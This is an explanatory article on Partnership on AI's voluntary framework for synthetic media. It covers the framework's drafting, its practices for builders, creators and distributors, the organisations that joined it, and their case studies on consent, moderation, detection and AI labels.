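# Partnership on AI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media

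## How the framework was written and what it asks for, 2019 to February 2023

Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, news organisations, universities and advocacy groups, released *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* on 27 February 2023. The framework makes twenty voluntary recommendations to organisations that build tools for synthetic media, create it or publish it. Synthetic media is images, audio, video or combinations of them that someone has generated or modified, usually with AI. Examples include a cloned voice reading an audiobook and a deepfake, a realistic video of a real person doing or saying something they never did. Ten organisations backed the framework at its launch, and eight more joined later that year. Little law covered synthetic media in early 2023. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and MIT Technology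 Review (2023) reported on the day of the launch that regulation in general lagged behind the technology.

### Partnership on AI and its work on media

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded PAI in September 2016 to "advance public understanding of AI" and work out good practice on its ethical problems (Google DeepMind, 2016). Apple joined the following year. The membership has since passed 120 organisations, most of them from civil society, according to the interview study *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025). Leibowicz had run PAI's media programme and worked on the framework.

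Member companies make a yearly charitable contribution, and public-benefit members pay nothing. In 2025 companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). Several of the paying companies sell products that the framework addresses, so safeguards against their influence matter. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, PAI's bylaws require as many board members from nonprofits as from companies, company money is not earmarked, and directors have no say over the findings of individual projects. Leibowicz grants that some people have found PAI too close to industry, but thinks this tension is typical of organizations that bring different sectors together.

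Partnership on AI (PAI) began work on synthetic media in 2018 with an expert group co-chaired by Facebook and WITNESS, a human rights organisation specialising in video. In September 2019, PAI replaced the group with a standing committee on AI and media integrity, whose first members included the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, *The New York Times*, Facebook, Microsoft and WITNESS. The committee's first job was to oversee the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition started by Facebook for software that can tell deepfakes from genuine video. Members helped set the scoring, the leaderboard and the rules for access to the finished models, as described in PAI's *On AI & Media Integrity*.

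Of the 2,114 participants in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, the best on the public test videos classified 82.56% correctly. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen, and the winning model classified 65.18% correctly. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) called detection "still very much an unsolved problem" and suggested looking beyond the pixels to context and provenance, meaning information about where a file came from and how people changed it. Most of the framework's technical practices likewise involve marking synthetic media when it is made, so that nobody has to guess later.

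### A year of drafting

The project began as a "Synthetic Media Code of Conduct". Partnership on AI (PAI) announced in *PAI Developing Ethical Guidelines for Synthetic Media* that WITNESS, Adobe and Microsoft would take leading roles. Drafting ran from January 2022 to January 2023. The media integrity committee and a separate working group each met every two weeks. PAI also consulted a group of synthetic media start-ups, a working group on computational disinformation and its own members.

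In the summer PAI released a third version for public comment, with a deadline of 9 September. By then it had held seven convenings and more than 25 sessions with individual stakeholders. Partnership on AI's *PAI Seeks Public Comment on the Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022) still listed some basic questions as open, including whether the code should apply to children, what kind of disclosure could work for open-source projects, and how to think about consent.

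More than 50 organisations helped refine the text, and PAI says over 100 stakeholders gave feedback. The Q&A accompanying the web edition, *PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, describes PAI as "the primary arbiter of the Framework's language". It also says PAI "intentionally limited the involvement of policymakers in drafting", though PAI intended the framework to complement legislation, including the AI Act.

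Partnership on AI's summer draft, *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), was written in the organisations' own voice, in sentences beginning "we will". After negotiations, the final text made recommendations in the imperative and dropped the word "code" from its title. PAI likens the document to a constitution rather than a set of laws. The final text also narrowed several duties and expanded a few.

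### Scope, techniques and harms

Practices 1 to 3 apply to everyone. Organisations should work together on research, media literacy and policy against harmful uses (1), keep refining the distinction between responsible and harmful uses (2), and pursue "reasonable mitigation strategies" when somebody uses synthetic media to do harm (3).

PAI attaches to these a list of six techniques that can serve either end:

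- representing any person, company, news organisation, government body or other entity;
- creating realistic fake personas;
- showing a specific individual acting or speaking in a way they did not;
- showing events or interactions that never happened;
- inserting synthetic elements into authentic media, or removing authentic ones;
- generating entire scenes or soundscapes.

The draft mentioned deception in describing some of these techniques, for instance fake personas "intended to deceive". The final list is neutral, which seems right, since a satirist and a swindler may use the same software in the same way. Readers therefore can't tell good uses from bad by the technique alone, and need the list of harms in the second appendix to do so.

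The framework lists fourteen harmful uses of synthetic media. Some are crimes against a particular victim: impersonation to gain information or privileges, deceptive or harassing calls and messages, financial fraud, extortion, the exploitation of children, bullying, defamation, and sexual content without consent. The others mostly concern institutions and the public: disinformation, interference with elections, market manipulation, espionage, incitement to hatred or violence, and fake accounts created in bulk to "manufacture public opinion". All fourteen are things people do with a model's output, but two critics who spoke to MIT Technology Review thought the model itself deserved attention. Ilke Demir, a researcher at Intel, pointed out that a generator that only draws white people also does harm, and Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that the framework included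 no duty to keep toxic material out of training data.

The first appendix limits the framework to audiovisual media, mainly the highly realistic kind. The framework doesn't cover synthetic text, although PAI thinks the guidance may be useful there too. The appendix also notes that what an audience takes to be real depends on its media literacy, and that even a crude fake can harm someone, as in intimate image abuse.

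### Direct and indirect disclosure

Most of the practices that follow depend on direct or indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a label, a caption or a spoken notice. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file for software to read. PAI's examples include metadata, traceable elements in training data, and cryptographic provenance records such as those of C2PA, an open standard for attaching signed histories to media files. A disclosure statement that appears in only one frame of a video also counts as indirect, presumably because it passes too quickly for a viewer to read.

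The two kinds of disclosure work together when a platform's software detects a signal embedded in an uploaded file and displays a label in response. Without such a step, the audience learns nothing from the signal.

Partnership on AI (PAI) lists "watermarking" as direct disclosure, but that fits only visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner of a picture. An invisible watermark, a pattern hidden in the image or sound that only a matching detector can find, is a form of indirect disclosure, and practice 6 mentions "steganographic" (hidden) marks under that heading. PAI separated visible from invisible watermarks in a later glossary. Anyone who uses the 2023 text as a checklist should make the same distinction, because a builder could otherwise claim to have informed viewers with a mark they cannot perceive.

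### What builders should do

Builders are the start-ups, academic researchers, open-source developers, app stores and social media platforms that make the tools and infrastructure. Under the framework, they should tell users what their tools can do and what the risks are (4), and "take steps to provide disclosure mechanisms" for creators and distributors (5). Under the draft, builders were to "require disclosure" when not knowing that the material was synthetic would change its effect.

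Practice 6 matters most for builders. In it, PAI asks them to "make best efforts to apply indirect disclosure elements" when they develop code and datasets, train models and apply software. PAI sets no minimum standard, such as requiring a mark to survive compression or a screenshot, and it concedes in the same practice that durable marking is an open research problem. A company that embeds easily lost metadata and a company that builds a robust watermark could both claim to comply.

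The practice on data sharing was weakened the most during drafting. In the summer version, builders would "commit to sharing relevant data" from their generators with people who develop detectors, but under the final practice 7 they support research into what data might usefully be shared. Practice 8 asks for technology that is "as forensically detectable as possible" but "without stifling innovation in photorealism", and for durable, openly available marks that respect privacy. Detectability and photorealism are in tension, since more realistic output tends to leave fewer traces, and PAI does not rank them. Practice 9 asks builders to publish a policy on ethical use, with restrictions that they "seek to enforce".

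### What creators should do

The framework counts anyone who makes or commissions synthetic media as a creator, from a production company to a hobbyist. Practice 11 asks creators to disclose any synthetic parts of their work, "especially" when not knowing about them would change how the audience sees the content, and to use any disclosure tools the builder has supplied. The word "especially" leaves it unclear whether trivial cases count. Hardly anyone would want a label for a colour correction done with AI, but the practice arguably covers it.

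Practice 10 covers consent and also asks creators to be open about their ethical approach and about the limits and risks of synthetic content. The draft told creators to "ensure transparent and informed consent" from the people they depict. The final version says they should be transparent about how they received informed consent, "appropriate to product and context", except where the use serves "reasonable artistic, satirical, or expressive ends". This wording implies that creators have obtained consent but does not explicitly require them to. The exception is also ambiguous, since it could excuse an artist from asking for the subject's consent or only from explaining to the audience how the subject gave it.

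PAI also does not define "reasonable". WITNESS, which took part in the drafting from the start, wrote that no clear line separates genuine satire from malicious material, and that people can call legitimate work harmful in order to silence it. WITNESS favours disclosure partly because a label does not depend on anyone's reading of the creator's intentions.

### What distributors should do

PAI divides distributors into active ones, such as broadcasters, which mostly carry their own content and make editorial decisions about it, and passive ones, such as social media platforms, which mostly host other people's. PAI asks both to publish a policy on synthetic media and seek to enforce it (13), and to disclose when they "confidently detect" synthetic content from third parties (12).

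The scope of practice 12 depends largely on the word "confidently," but PAI specifies neither a level of confidence nor a tolerable error rate. The practice also does not require platforms to look for synthetic media. PAI dropped a clause from the draft that would have had platforms publicly report their detection rates, including false positives and false negatives, so that outsiders could judge how far to trust a platform's confidence.

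Detection is still not dependable. *DF26* (2026), a benchmark of videos from generators new to the detectors, tested two leading systems that analyse movement over time. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, so 50% amounts to guessing. The two systems scored 94.3% and 92.3% on an older benchmark, but 49.8% and 63.1% on the new one. A platform that relied on such tools and was honest about them would rarely be confident in their results, and would then have to do almost nothing under practice 12. The practice matters mainly where builders have followed practice 6 and marked their output so that it can be identified.

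The framework's four further practices for active distributors include making "prompt adjustments" when they realise they have unknowingly carried harmful synthetic content (14). They should also avoid showing unattributed or harmful synthetic media unless it is labelled so clearly that "no reasonable viewer or reader could take it to not be synthetic" (15). The draft had set no such standard for labels, and had told active distributors to avoid "distributing unattributed synthetic media content or misrepresenting sources with the intent to deceive". The framework also asks them to "work towards" provenance systems for both authentic and synthetic media (16).

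Practice 17 asks active distributors to ensure that both the creator and the people depicted have given informed consent to distribution, even if consent was already given for making the piece. PAI makes no exception here for art or satire. Read literally, the framework allows a satirist to make a piece without the subject's consent but does not allow a broadcaster to air it. The framework has no consent practice for passive distributors, though the draft applied one to both kinds of distributor.

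Platforms instead have a duty to identify harmful synthetic media by "reasonable technical methods, user reporting, and staff measures" (18), to label, downrank or remove it once they know of it (19), and to explain to users what they may post (20). Practice 19 is broader than the draft's equivalent, which covered only harmful material that was also "intentionally misleading."

### One video, four organisations

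Suppose a start-up sells face-swapping software. A filmmaker uses it to put a retired footballer's face on an actor, who delivers an imagined half-time speech. A broadcaster shows the film, and a viewer uploads forty seconds of it to a social platform.

The start-up should have explained the tool's capabilities and risks (4), offered the filmmaker a way to add a caption (5), embedded a signal in the output (6), worked on keeping its output detectable (8) and published its terms of use (9). Its duty to support research on data sharing (7) is unrelated to this film. None of the builders' practices requires the start-up to find out whether the footballer agreed.

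The filmmaker faces that question first. Under practice 10, he should tell viewers how he obtained her consent, unless he considers the scene reasonable artistic expression. Practice 11 applies either way, and especially here, because viewers could easily mistake the speech for archive footage, so he puts a caption under the scene.

The broadcaster's caption partly meets practice 15, and its published policy covers practice 13. Under practice 16, it should preserve or add a provenance record. It should also check that the footballer consents to the broadcast (practice 17), and if she refuses, it cannot rely on the filmmaker's artistic licence. If the filmmaker had concealed the face swap, practice 12 would apply if the broadcaster confidently detected it, and practice 14 would apply if the broadcaster learned afterwards that it had aired something harmful.

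The uploaded clip is a screen recording with the caption cropped out. The metadata is gone, but an invisible watermark may have survived. Practice 12 calls for a label if the platform's software finds a watermark; otherwise, the clip can circulate unlabelled without breaching that practice. If the uploader presents the speech as real to damage the footballer's reputation, that use of the clip is one of the fourteen harms. Practice 3 then applies, and practices 18 and 19 oblige the platform to look for the clip and act. PAI's roles overlap, so a platform that offered its own face-swapping filter would also be a builder, and practices 4 to 9 would apply to it as well.

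### Who joined, and on what terms

The table sorts the eighteen supporters by their main role.

| Main role | Launch partners, February 2023 | Joined June to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | Adobe, OpenAI, D-ID and Synthesia (AI video), Respeecher (voice cloning) | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Truepic (provenance technology) |
| Active distributors | BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada | none |
| Passive distributors | TikTok, Bumble (a dating app) | Google, Meta and Microsoft again, through their platforms |
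| Civil society and research | WITNESS | Code for Africa (digital democracy), Meedan (technology nonprofit), Thorn (child safety), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI |

Any such grouping is approximate. Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, treat the BBC as both a creator and a distributor, and note that civil society groups do not usually build, create or distribute synthetic media. Meta and Microsoft joined on 14 June, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023), and Google joined a month later. The remaining five had joined by 26 September, when Truepic (2023) announced that it had joined and named the other four.

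Joining committed an organisation to fairly little. It had to take part in PAI's "community of practice", attend one or two meetings in 2023, and contribute a case each year on how the framework applied to its work. PAI planned to review the text every year and ruled out auditing or certifying anyone. The BBC's statement of support was guarded. In Partnership on AI's *Industry Leaders and Advocates Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media*, the broadcaster said it looked forward to reflecting the work in its editorial guidelines "as appropriate".

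Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that "voluntary guidelines and principles rarely work". He wanted watermarks to be mandatory, and app stores and cloud providers to ban services that let people make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. The magazine also noted that Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion anyone could download and run, had not signed the framework.

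## The first case studies, March 2024: anonymity, consent and moderation

PAI published the first eleven case studies on 12 March 2024. The ten launch partners wrote one each, as they had promised on joining, and PAI wrote the other. All used the same template, with headings for the organisation's background, the challenge, the objective, the practice it applied, the obstacles, the benefits and the lessons. The writers chose their own subjects. Leibowicz and Cardona, who analysed the cases for PAI, report that some described a single hard decision and others a general policy, although PAI pressed for detail.

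The organisations wrote these case studies themselves, and PAI did not use them to test compliance. The template also encouraged positive accounts. Under "benefits" PAI asked what opportunities the framework had created for the organisation, and under "obstacles" it asked which ones the organisation had overcome. PAI did not include a heading for where the organisation had fallen short.

Two of the cases are older than the framework. The BBC broadcast its programme in December 2022, when it could have seen drafts, but the video company D-ID made its videos in 2021, before drafting had begun. D-ID writes that it was "careful to follow the Framework's exhortation" to be open about its tools, but it can't have been following the framework in 2021. Such a case can show whether the framework fits a decision that people had already reached by other means, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

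### Two broadcasters with the same problem

In Partnership on AI's *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*, the BBC describes making a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, whose members traditionally keep their identity private outside meetings. All the main interviewees needed a disguise. The BBC judged that blurring so many faces would badly weaken the programme, and a blurred face can make viewers think of a criminal. The producers gave the interviewees synthetic faces instead, which everyone agreed to before filming. The programme disclosed this at no extra cost: the narrator described the technique at the start, and a caption reading "Faces have been digitally altered" came up whenever one of the interviewees appeared. The swaps themselves cost extra money, and the crew had to film all the key interviews on one day, earlier than usual, so that conditions matched.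 One man's beard made his swap harder.

In Canada, a local CBC News team needed to conceal the identity of one source, a teacher in his early fifties who had lost tens of thousands of dollars to an online romance fraud and had not told his family or friends. (CBC altered some details of the case for publication.) The producers found software that would turn their footage of him into a virtual man of similar age, with a different voice but the same tone and emotion.

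CBC's standards office refused, for reasons set out in Partnership on AI's *How CBC News decided against using AI*. The software company was not open about what it did with private data, so in a more sensitive story somebody might try to get the original video from the company. CBC also did not know how the software composed its faces. The virtual man might resemble a real stranger, or keep enough of the source's features to identify him. CBC was reluctant to invent an identity because a face and a voice leave the audience with a subconscious impression of a personality, even when they are labelled. It also doubted that enough viewers understood the technology for a label to work for everyone.

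Part of the difference is that the BBC had commissioned a production company and a graphics house, while CBC was looking at a product whose workings it could not inspect. The BBC shared some of CBC's worries. It noted that doing the work in-house would keep interviewees' likenesses away from outside firms, and it wondered whether a more attractive face might change how viewers feel about a speaker. It treated that question as a subject for future research rather than a reason to stop.

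At root, the BBC and CBC disagreed about whether viewers understand a caption, and neither had evidence. The BBC says it did not assess what audiences made of the swaps or the notices. CBC says it had no readily available data. CBC settled the doubt with a strict rule that it "cannot compromise on even a small possibility of misleading the audience". That rule is hard to apply evenly, since a blurred face also misleads if it makes a victim look like a suspect. A better argument for CBC's position is that blurring only withholds information, whereas a swapped face supplies false information.

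The framework gave no basis for choosing between the BBC's plan and CBC's. In both, the source cooperated and the broadcaster intended to tell the audience. The BBC found none of the fourteen listed harms relevant, and CBC could only suggest that its case was related to, but subtler than, disinformation about an individual. Practice 4, on openness about a tool's risks, comes closest to a reason for refusal, but it applies to the software company, and PAI doesn't advise broadcasters on what to do when the company fails to disclose those risks. A broadcaster can learn from the framework how to use a synthetic face openly, but must rely on its own rules to decide whether to use one. CBC says it made its decision entirely on that basis, and it has since ruled out AI-generated voices and likenesses for confidential sources. The BBC went on to make face swaps in-house for another production.

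### People who cannot consent

The interviewees in both broadcasters' cases could answer for themselves, but the women depicted in D-ID's case could not. In 2021 the Israeli company worked with the entrepreneur Shiran Mlamdovsky Somech on *Listen to My Voice*, a campaign that used actors' voices and animated photographs of five women who had died through domestic violence. The Algemeiner's *'I Was Murdered'* (2021) quotes a passage in which one of the women says, "I was Michal Sela," then names the husband who murdered her and asks viewers to listen.

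D-ID sought agreement from each woman's closest relatives (her parents, siblings or children) and turned to the extended family if it could not reach them. If relatives disagreed, it left the woman out. The families then helped write the scripts and approved the voice and the means of distribution, while domestic violence experts and a law firm advised. The company's account, Partnership on AI's *How AI video company D-ID received consent to digitally resurrect victims*, reports 10 million views in three days and a surge in calls to helplines, but gives no figures for the calls.

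A relative's agreement is not the same as the woman's own. D-ID concedes that it did not fully solve the problem of informed consent, and it asked PAI for guidance on the dead, whom the framework does not mention. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression* (2025) objects that creating an avatar of somebody who can no longer approve it is "literally putting words in someone's mouth". Some of the five women might not have wanted their marriages to become a public lesson. But no one alive was better placed than the relatives to guess what the women would have wanted, and D-ID understood the law to require much less than the family's unanimous agreement.

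*The Ethical Implications of Prosocial Synthetic Resuscitation* (2025) analysed viewers' comments on the campaign. Most supported the use of deepfakes for this cause, but the realism of the videos also led to fundamental misunderstandings of the technology, even though D-ID had put disclaimers on the website and on every social media post. People who leave comments are not a representative sample of viewers, but this is more evidence than either broadcaster had, and it lends some weight to CBC's worry about labels.

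WITNESS does not make synthetic media, so it analysed IAbuelas, a project by the artist Santiago Barros. Argentina's military dictatorship killed or disappeared 30,000 people. Around 500 children, born in detention or kidnapped with their parents, ended up in institutions or with families close to the armed forces. The Abuelas de Plaza de Mayo, grandmothers who search for these children, keep a public database with photographs of the parents. Barros combined these photographs in the image generator Midjourney to make portraits of the missing children as adults, and posted them on the IAbuelas Instagram account. He hoped to "stir the conscience" of people of the right age who had doubts about their origins.

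According to media reports, Barros did not ask the Abuelas or other relatives first. The only hints that the portraits were synthetic were hashtags such as "#midjourney". WITNESS knew of no reported harm, but it points out in Partnership on AI's *How much transparency does an artist need to provide* that people could mistake a portrait for a missing person's real appearance, which would hinder the search. The Abuelas praised the project but warned that only DNA matching can reliably connect a grandchild with a family. The account is now private at their request.

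WITNESS proposed that PAI amend the framework to stress the benefit of seeking consent whenever a real person's likeness is used as input to a generator or appears in its output. IAbuelas used the parents' real faces as input, though the faces it generated were not those of real people. WITNESS did not want to make consent mandatory, because it is sometimes impossible to obtain or beside the point, and named political satire as an exception worth spelling out. Consent can be impossible in a project like IAbuelas because the people its portraits are meant to depict, if they are alive, may not know their own identities, and the project's purpose was to find them. For the dead and the missing, WITNESS suggested contacting relatives or the person's estate, as the Mexican organisation Propuesta Cívica did for a deepfake of the murdered journalist Javier Valdez.

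### Politicians and satire

PAI's own case study, *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information*, concerns people with a much weaker claim to refuse. It examines three uses of cloned voices. In late September 2023, days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording circulated in which the party leader Michal Šimečka discussed buying votes from the Roma minority. It came out during a 48-hour ban on campaigning, which made it hard for his party to respond. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary.

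The third voice was that of Imran Khan, who was in jail in Pakistan. In February 2024, his party used it to congratulate supporters in a video labeled "authorized AI voice". PAI assumed that Khan had consented, but it had reservations about the label, which was in English although the voice spoke Urdu. Anyone who heard only the audio would also miss the label.

PAI holds that people in a democracy may satirize or parody a politician without the politician's consent, but may not deceive voters. None of the three recordings was satire, so they do not test the line between satire and deception. Leibowicz and Cardona imagine a harder case, in which a satirist makes a video of Biden in the Oval Office that mocks his gaffes but also shows him talking about how to vote. The video could be a joke or a cover for sending people to the wrong polling place.

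A filter that looks for names cannot distinguish satire from harmful uses. OpenAI avoided the problem by making its image generator refuse requests for politicians, which also blocked satirists. PAI would rather have builders allow satire and restrict harmful uses, and it suggests a special label for synthetic politicians that does not disrupt the story. PAI acknowledges that this approach has limits. Nobody knew who had made the Šimečka recording, and PAI thought it likely that the maker had used an open-source model, which anyone can run and alter without company oversight.

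### Moderation before and after a video exists

Synthesia sells software in which an avatar reads a customer's script, so the company can inspect the script before making the video. Partnership on AI's *How AI video startup Synthesia is scaling up content moderation* describes two safeguards: consent from the people whose likeness the company uses, and moderation "at the point of creation". Synthesia sorts content into the obviously harmful, the obviously harmless and a "gray zone", with examples involving sexual health and cryptocurrency. A script about contraception, for example, might come from a clinic or from a quack, and much of the wording could be the same.

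Synthesia's automated systems check content first and flag what needs a closer look, according to Diaz-Gomes in *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*. Synthesia has kept this order. The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026) reported that the company still assessed every script in advance in June 2026, when it brought in a specialist moderation firm.

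Respeecher clones voices, largely for film, television and games. It too relies on consent and moderation, and says in its description of its services that it obtains permission from the original voice owners. Labeling is a problem for the company because a notice that a character's voice is synthetic draws the audience's attention away from the story and to the technique. Creators had told Respeecher that labels "could disrupt narrative immersion". Partnership on AI's *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse* acknowledges that the framework contains no guidance on this.

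Leibowicz and Cardona point to *Welcome to Chechnya*, a documentary whose makers placed a halo over people with altered faces, making the label part of the picture. The halo suits a documentary, where viewers expect to learn who is in disguise. It does not really answer Respeecher, because a drama has no obvious place for one. A line in the credits might be enough, since practice 11 does not specify where a disclosure should appear.

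The dating company Bumble faced fraudsters who used synthetic faces to get past its checks. Since 2016, members have been able to earn a verification badge by taking a selfie in a pose chosen at random from 100. In the second half of 2022, the company noticed more profiles of people who did not exist, and some of these profiles had the badge. Partnership on AI's *How Bumble is preventing malicious AI-generated dating profiles* (2024) calls reliable detection of synthetic images "almost impossible, even to human eyes". Signed provenance records were also of little help, because so few images carried them that a missing record proved nothing.

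Bumble focused on behaviour instead. Its models analyse signals such as IP addresses, devices, swiping speed, the number of messages sent and complaints from other members. The idea is sound, since fraudsters can change a face more easily than their behaviour. The company then launched Deception Detector, and user reports of fake accounts, spam and scams fell by 45% within two months, according to OECD's *Bumble Deploys AI 'Deception Detector' to Reduce Fake Profiles and Scams* (2024). This does not necessarily mean there were 45% fewer fakes, because convincing fakes attract fewer complaints. Still, Bumble seems to have reduced a harm on PAI's list without using disclosure, the framework's main remedy.

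Honest members who alter their pictures were harder to deal with. Bumble treated it as non-malicious when, for example, someone edits a photo to appear in a place they have never visited. Its members may judge such edits more strictly. In a later Bumble poll, 71% of Gen Z and millennial respondents counted AI-generated pictures of that kind as catfishing (deceiving people with a false identity), according to BW Businessworld's *Bumble introduces new AI safeguards to combat deceptive behaviour on dating platform*.

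TikTok faced a similar difficulty when it asked users to label their own posts. Its case study covers a toggle, announced in TikTok's *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023), for content that generative AI has wholly made or "significantly edited". The company lists the threshold for requiring disclosure as one of its challenges in Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*. Users have to judge what counts as "significantly edited", and those who want to deceive can leave the toggle off. TikTok therefore also began testing automatic labels and asked builders to embed more signals that its software could detect. By November 2025, its labels also indicated whether they came from detection, the creator or one of TikTok's own AI tools, according to TikTok (2025). This is a sensible addition because disclosure by the creator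 is better evidence than automatic detection.

### Seven best practices and the power of toolmakers

From these cases, and from those of Adobe and OpenAI on marking AI-generated images, Leibowicz and Cardona drew seven best practices:

1. Builders and creators should moderate content, instead of leaving it all to distributors.
2. Organisations should balance expression against safety and document how they decide gray-area cases.
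3. Builders and creators should adopt indirect disclosure, so that distributors can recognise synthetic media.
4. The public needs broader education about synthetic media if labels are to work.
5. Creative works should carry labels too, but with more care for the work than a purely informative piece requires.
6. Creators should seek consent when they use a real person's likeness, and if that person cannot give it they "still have an obligation to solicit informed consent".
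7. Creators of satire should consider power, whether the subject is a public figure, and the risk of unintended harm.

Some of these practices go further than the cases behind them. WITNESS wanted the framework to recommend consent but explicitly not require it, yet the sixth practice refers to an obligation. That practice also does not specify whom a creator should ask for consent when the person depicted has died, though D-ID and WITNESS both point to the family. The fourth practice draws heavily on CBC's case, whereas the BBC had gone ahead without waiting for the public to be better educated.

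Moderation by toolmakers is the most contested of the seven. Critics say it stifles expression and innovation and gives a few institutions too much power. Leibowicz and Cardona take the point seriously, but reply that harm is harder to prevent if nobody acts until a video reaches a platform. A toolmaker's check adds a safeguard to the platform's own. Leibowicz and Cardona accept that gray-area judgments are often subjective, so they want toolmakers to document their decisions and disclose how they make them.

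Disclosure of this kind would let outsiders see how a company uses its power, but it would not reduce that power. If a platform removes a video, the maker can post it elsewhere, but if a builder refuses to generate it, there is no video unless the user finds another tool. Synthesia told the British regulator Ofcom that it does not share the idea of the internet as a "public town square" where anything goes. That position is reasonable for one company with many competitors, but it would be much less so if a handful of firms supplied most of the tools and refused the same subjects. The public also cannot count on seeing the decisions, since Leibowicz and Cardona themselves say that voluntary commitments alone will not guarantee that companies document them.

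## Audience labels and the limits of a voluntary scheme, 2024 to 2026

Eight organisations joined the framework after its launch, and each had to submit a case study to PAI. PAI published five in November 2024 and the last three in 2025. Microsoft and Truepic wrote about provenance records. The other six case studies mostly concern direct disclosure, and several writers doubted how much a label can do.

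### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's labelling policy grew out of a video edited without AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of Joe Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to loop one moment and make his behaviour seem inappropriate. Meta left it up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule, because Meta's rule on altered media covered only AI edits. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board also recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

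From May 2024, Meta labeled posts "Made with AI" if the uploader declared using AI or if Meta's software found a standard AI signal in the file. Photographers then found this misleading label on real photographs that they had only retouched with AI tools. In July, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content either made or edited with AI, as described in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new wording no longer implied that photographers had faked their work, but viewers had to tap on it to learn more.

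Users rarely tapped Meta's label or otherwise acted on it. Between 1 and 29 October 2024, the label appeared more than 380 billion times on Facebook and drew about 26 million actions, or about one for every 15,000 appearances. On Instagram, it appeared over a trillion times and drew some 60 million actions, or about one for every 17,000 appearances. Meta counts an appearance whenever the label loads, so many of these users may not have noticed it.

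On 2 December 2026, Meta tightened its labelling rules. Users of Facebook and Instagram must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, but not obviously unreal content or minimally edited images. Meta limits the reach of posts it catches without a label, and the user can then add a label or ask for a review. Meta will stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts. Harrison Dupré's *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) leaves open whether Meta will enforce the rules effectively.

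The exemption for small edits makes the penalty fairer. According to Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, one platform had told PAI that many creators did not know they had used AI. Under the 2024 threshold, Meta would have penalized some of them for retouching a photograph. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the new rules still put more of the burden on creators. As with TikTok's toggle, the platform has to detect creators who do not disclose their AI use.

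### What viewers infer from a label

Google argues that even an accurate label can leave people worse at judging what to trust if it shows only whether AI was involved. In Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, the company recommends prominent labels where deceptive content could do serious harm, but not everywhere.

Partnership on AI's *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* describes two effects that Google took into account. Under the "implied authenticity effect", people who see labels on some AI content may assume that everything without one is genuine. The "liar's dividend" is the advantage dishonest people gain once fakes are common, because they can dismiss a genuine recording as synthetic. Google also wants people to ask questions such as where a picture came from, how old it is and where else it has appeared, and its "About this image" feature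 is meant to help with this.

Google runs YouTube and sells image generators, so it benefits if labels stay discreet. But First Draft, a nonprofit that worked on misinformation, had the same worry. In an earlier project with PAI, it had warned that labels might have unintended effects, citing research on warnings attached to false headlines. The argument also applies more broadly than Google suggests, since any scheme that misses much of the synthetic media in circulation will make what it misses look genuine, however detailed its labels are.

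PAI's case studies also found that many people take "AI-generated" to mean "false", though platforms intend the label as a neutral description. Leibowicz heard about the same problem in her interviews. Audiences want to know whether something is true, but the companies that write the labels would rather not decide. One interviewee suggested that disclosure should work like a recipe, with AI as one ingredient among several.

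### Material and immaterial edits

Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* recommends that platforms reserve specific, noticeable labels for material uses of AI, which change what a piece of media means. It also recommends that platforms offer context about all media, whether or not anyone used AI on it.

PAI lists three kinds of use as typically material: content about elections and current events, photorealistic content, and changes that make someone appear to do or say something they did not. It lists three as typically immaterial: cosmetic changes such as colour correction, removing visual noise, and the aesthetic editing that photographers commonly do. But PAI notes that colour correction may become material if it changes a politician's skin colour, so it thinks contexts such as elections need specific treatment.

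That exception shows that the lists are useful as examples but can't replace judging whether an edit gives viewers a false belief. Suppose a photographer takes a candidate's portrait under yellowish office lights. Correcting the colour makes the face look closer to how it did in the room, so a label would be pointless. An opponent could use the same tool on the same portrait to darken the candidate's skin and appeal to racial prejudice. Both edits are colour correction and both concern an election, but only the second gives viewers a false belief about the candidate. PAI had come close to this principle in practice 11, which emphasised synthetic parts that change how people see the content.

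Software cannot easily apply the principle either. A file's editing history might show that someone adjusted the colour, but not why they did it or whether the result is misleading. Meta's exemption for minimal edits could well cover the darkened portrait.

Partnership on AI (PAI) accepts that a complete definition of a material edit is probably impossible. It therefore wants all content to carry context about how it was made, so that people can judge for themselves instead of having a few companies decide for them. In PAI's example, a user who can see that a picture of a fire at the local town hall came from an AI tool may conclude that it is safe to attend an event there.

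Audiences also need context for genuine media. Leibowicz (2024) recalls in *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* that when Biden announced his withdrawal from the 2024 election in a letter on X, some people claimed that the signature was fake. The letter was real, so an AI label could not have helped, but a trustworthy record of its origin might have.

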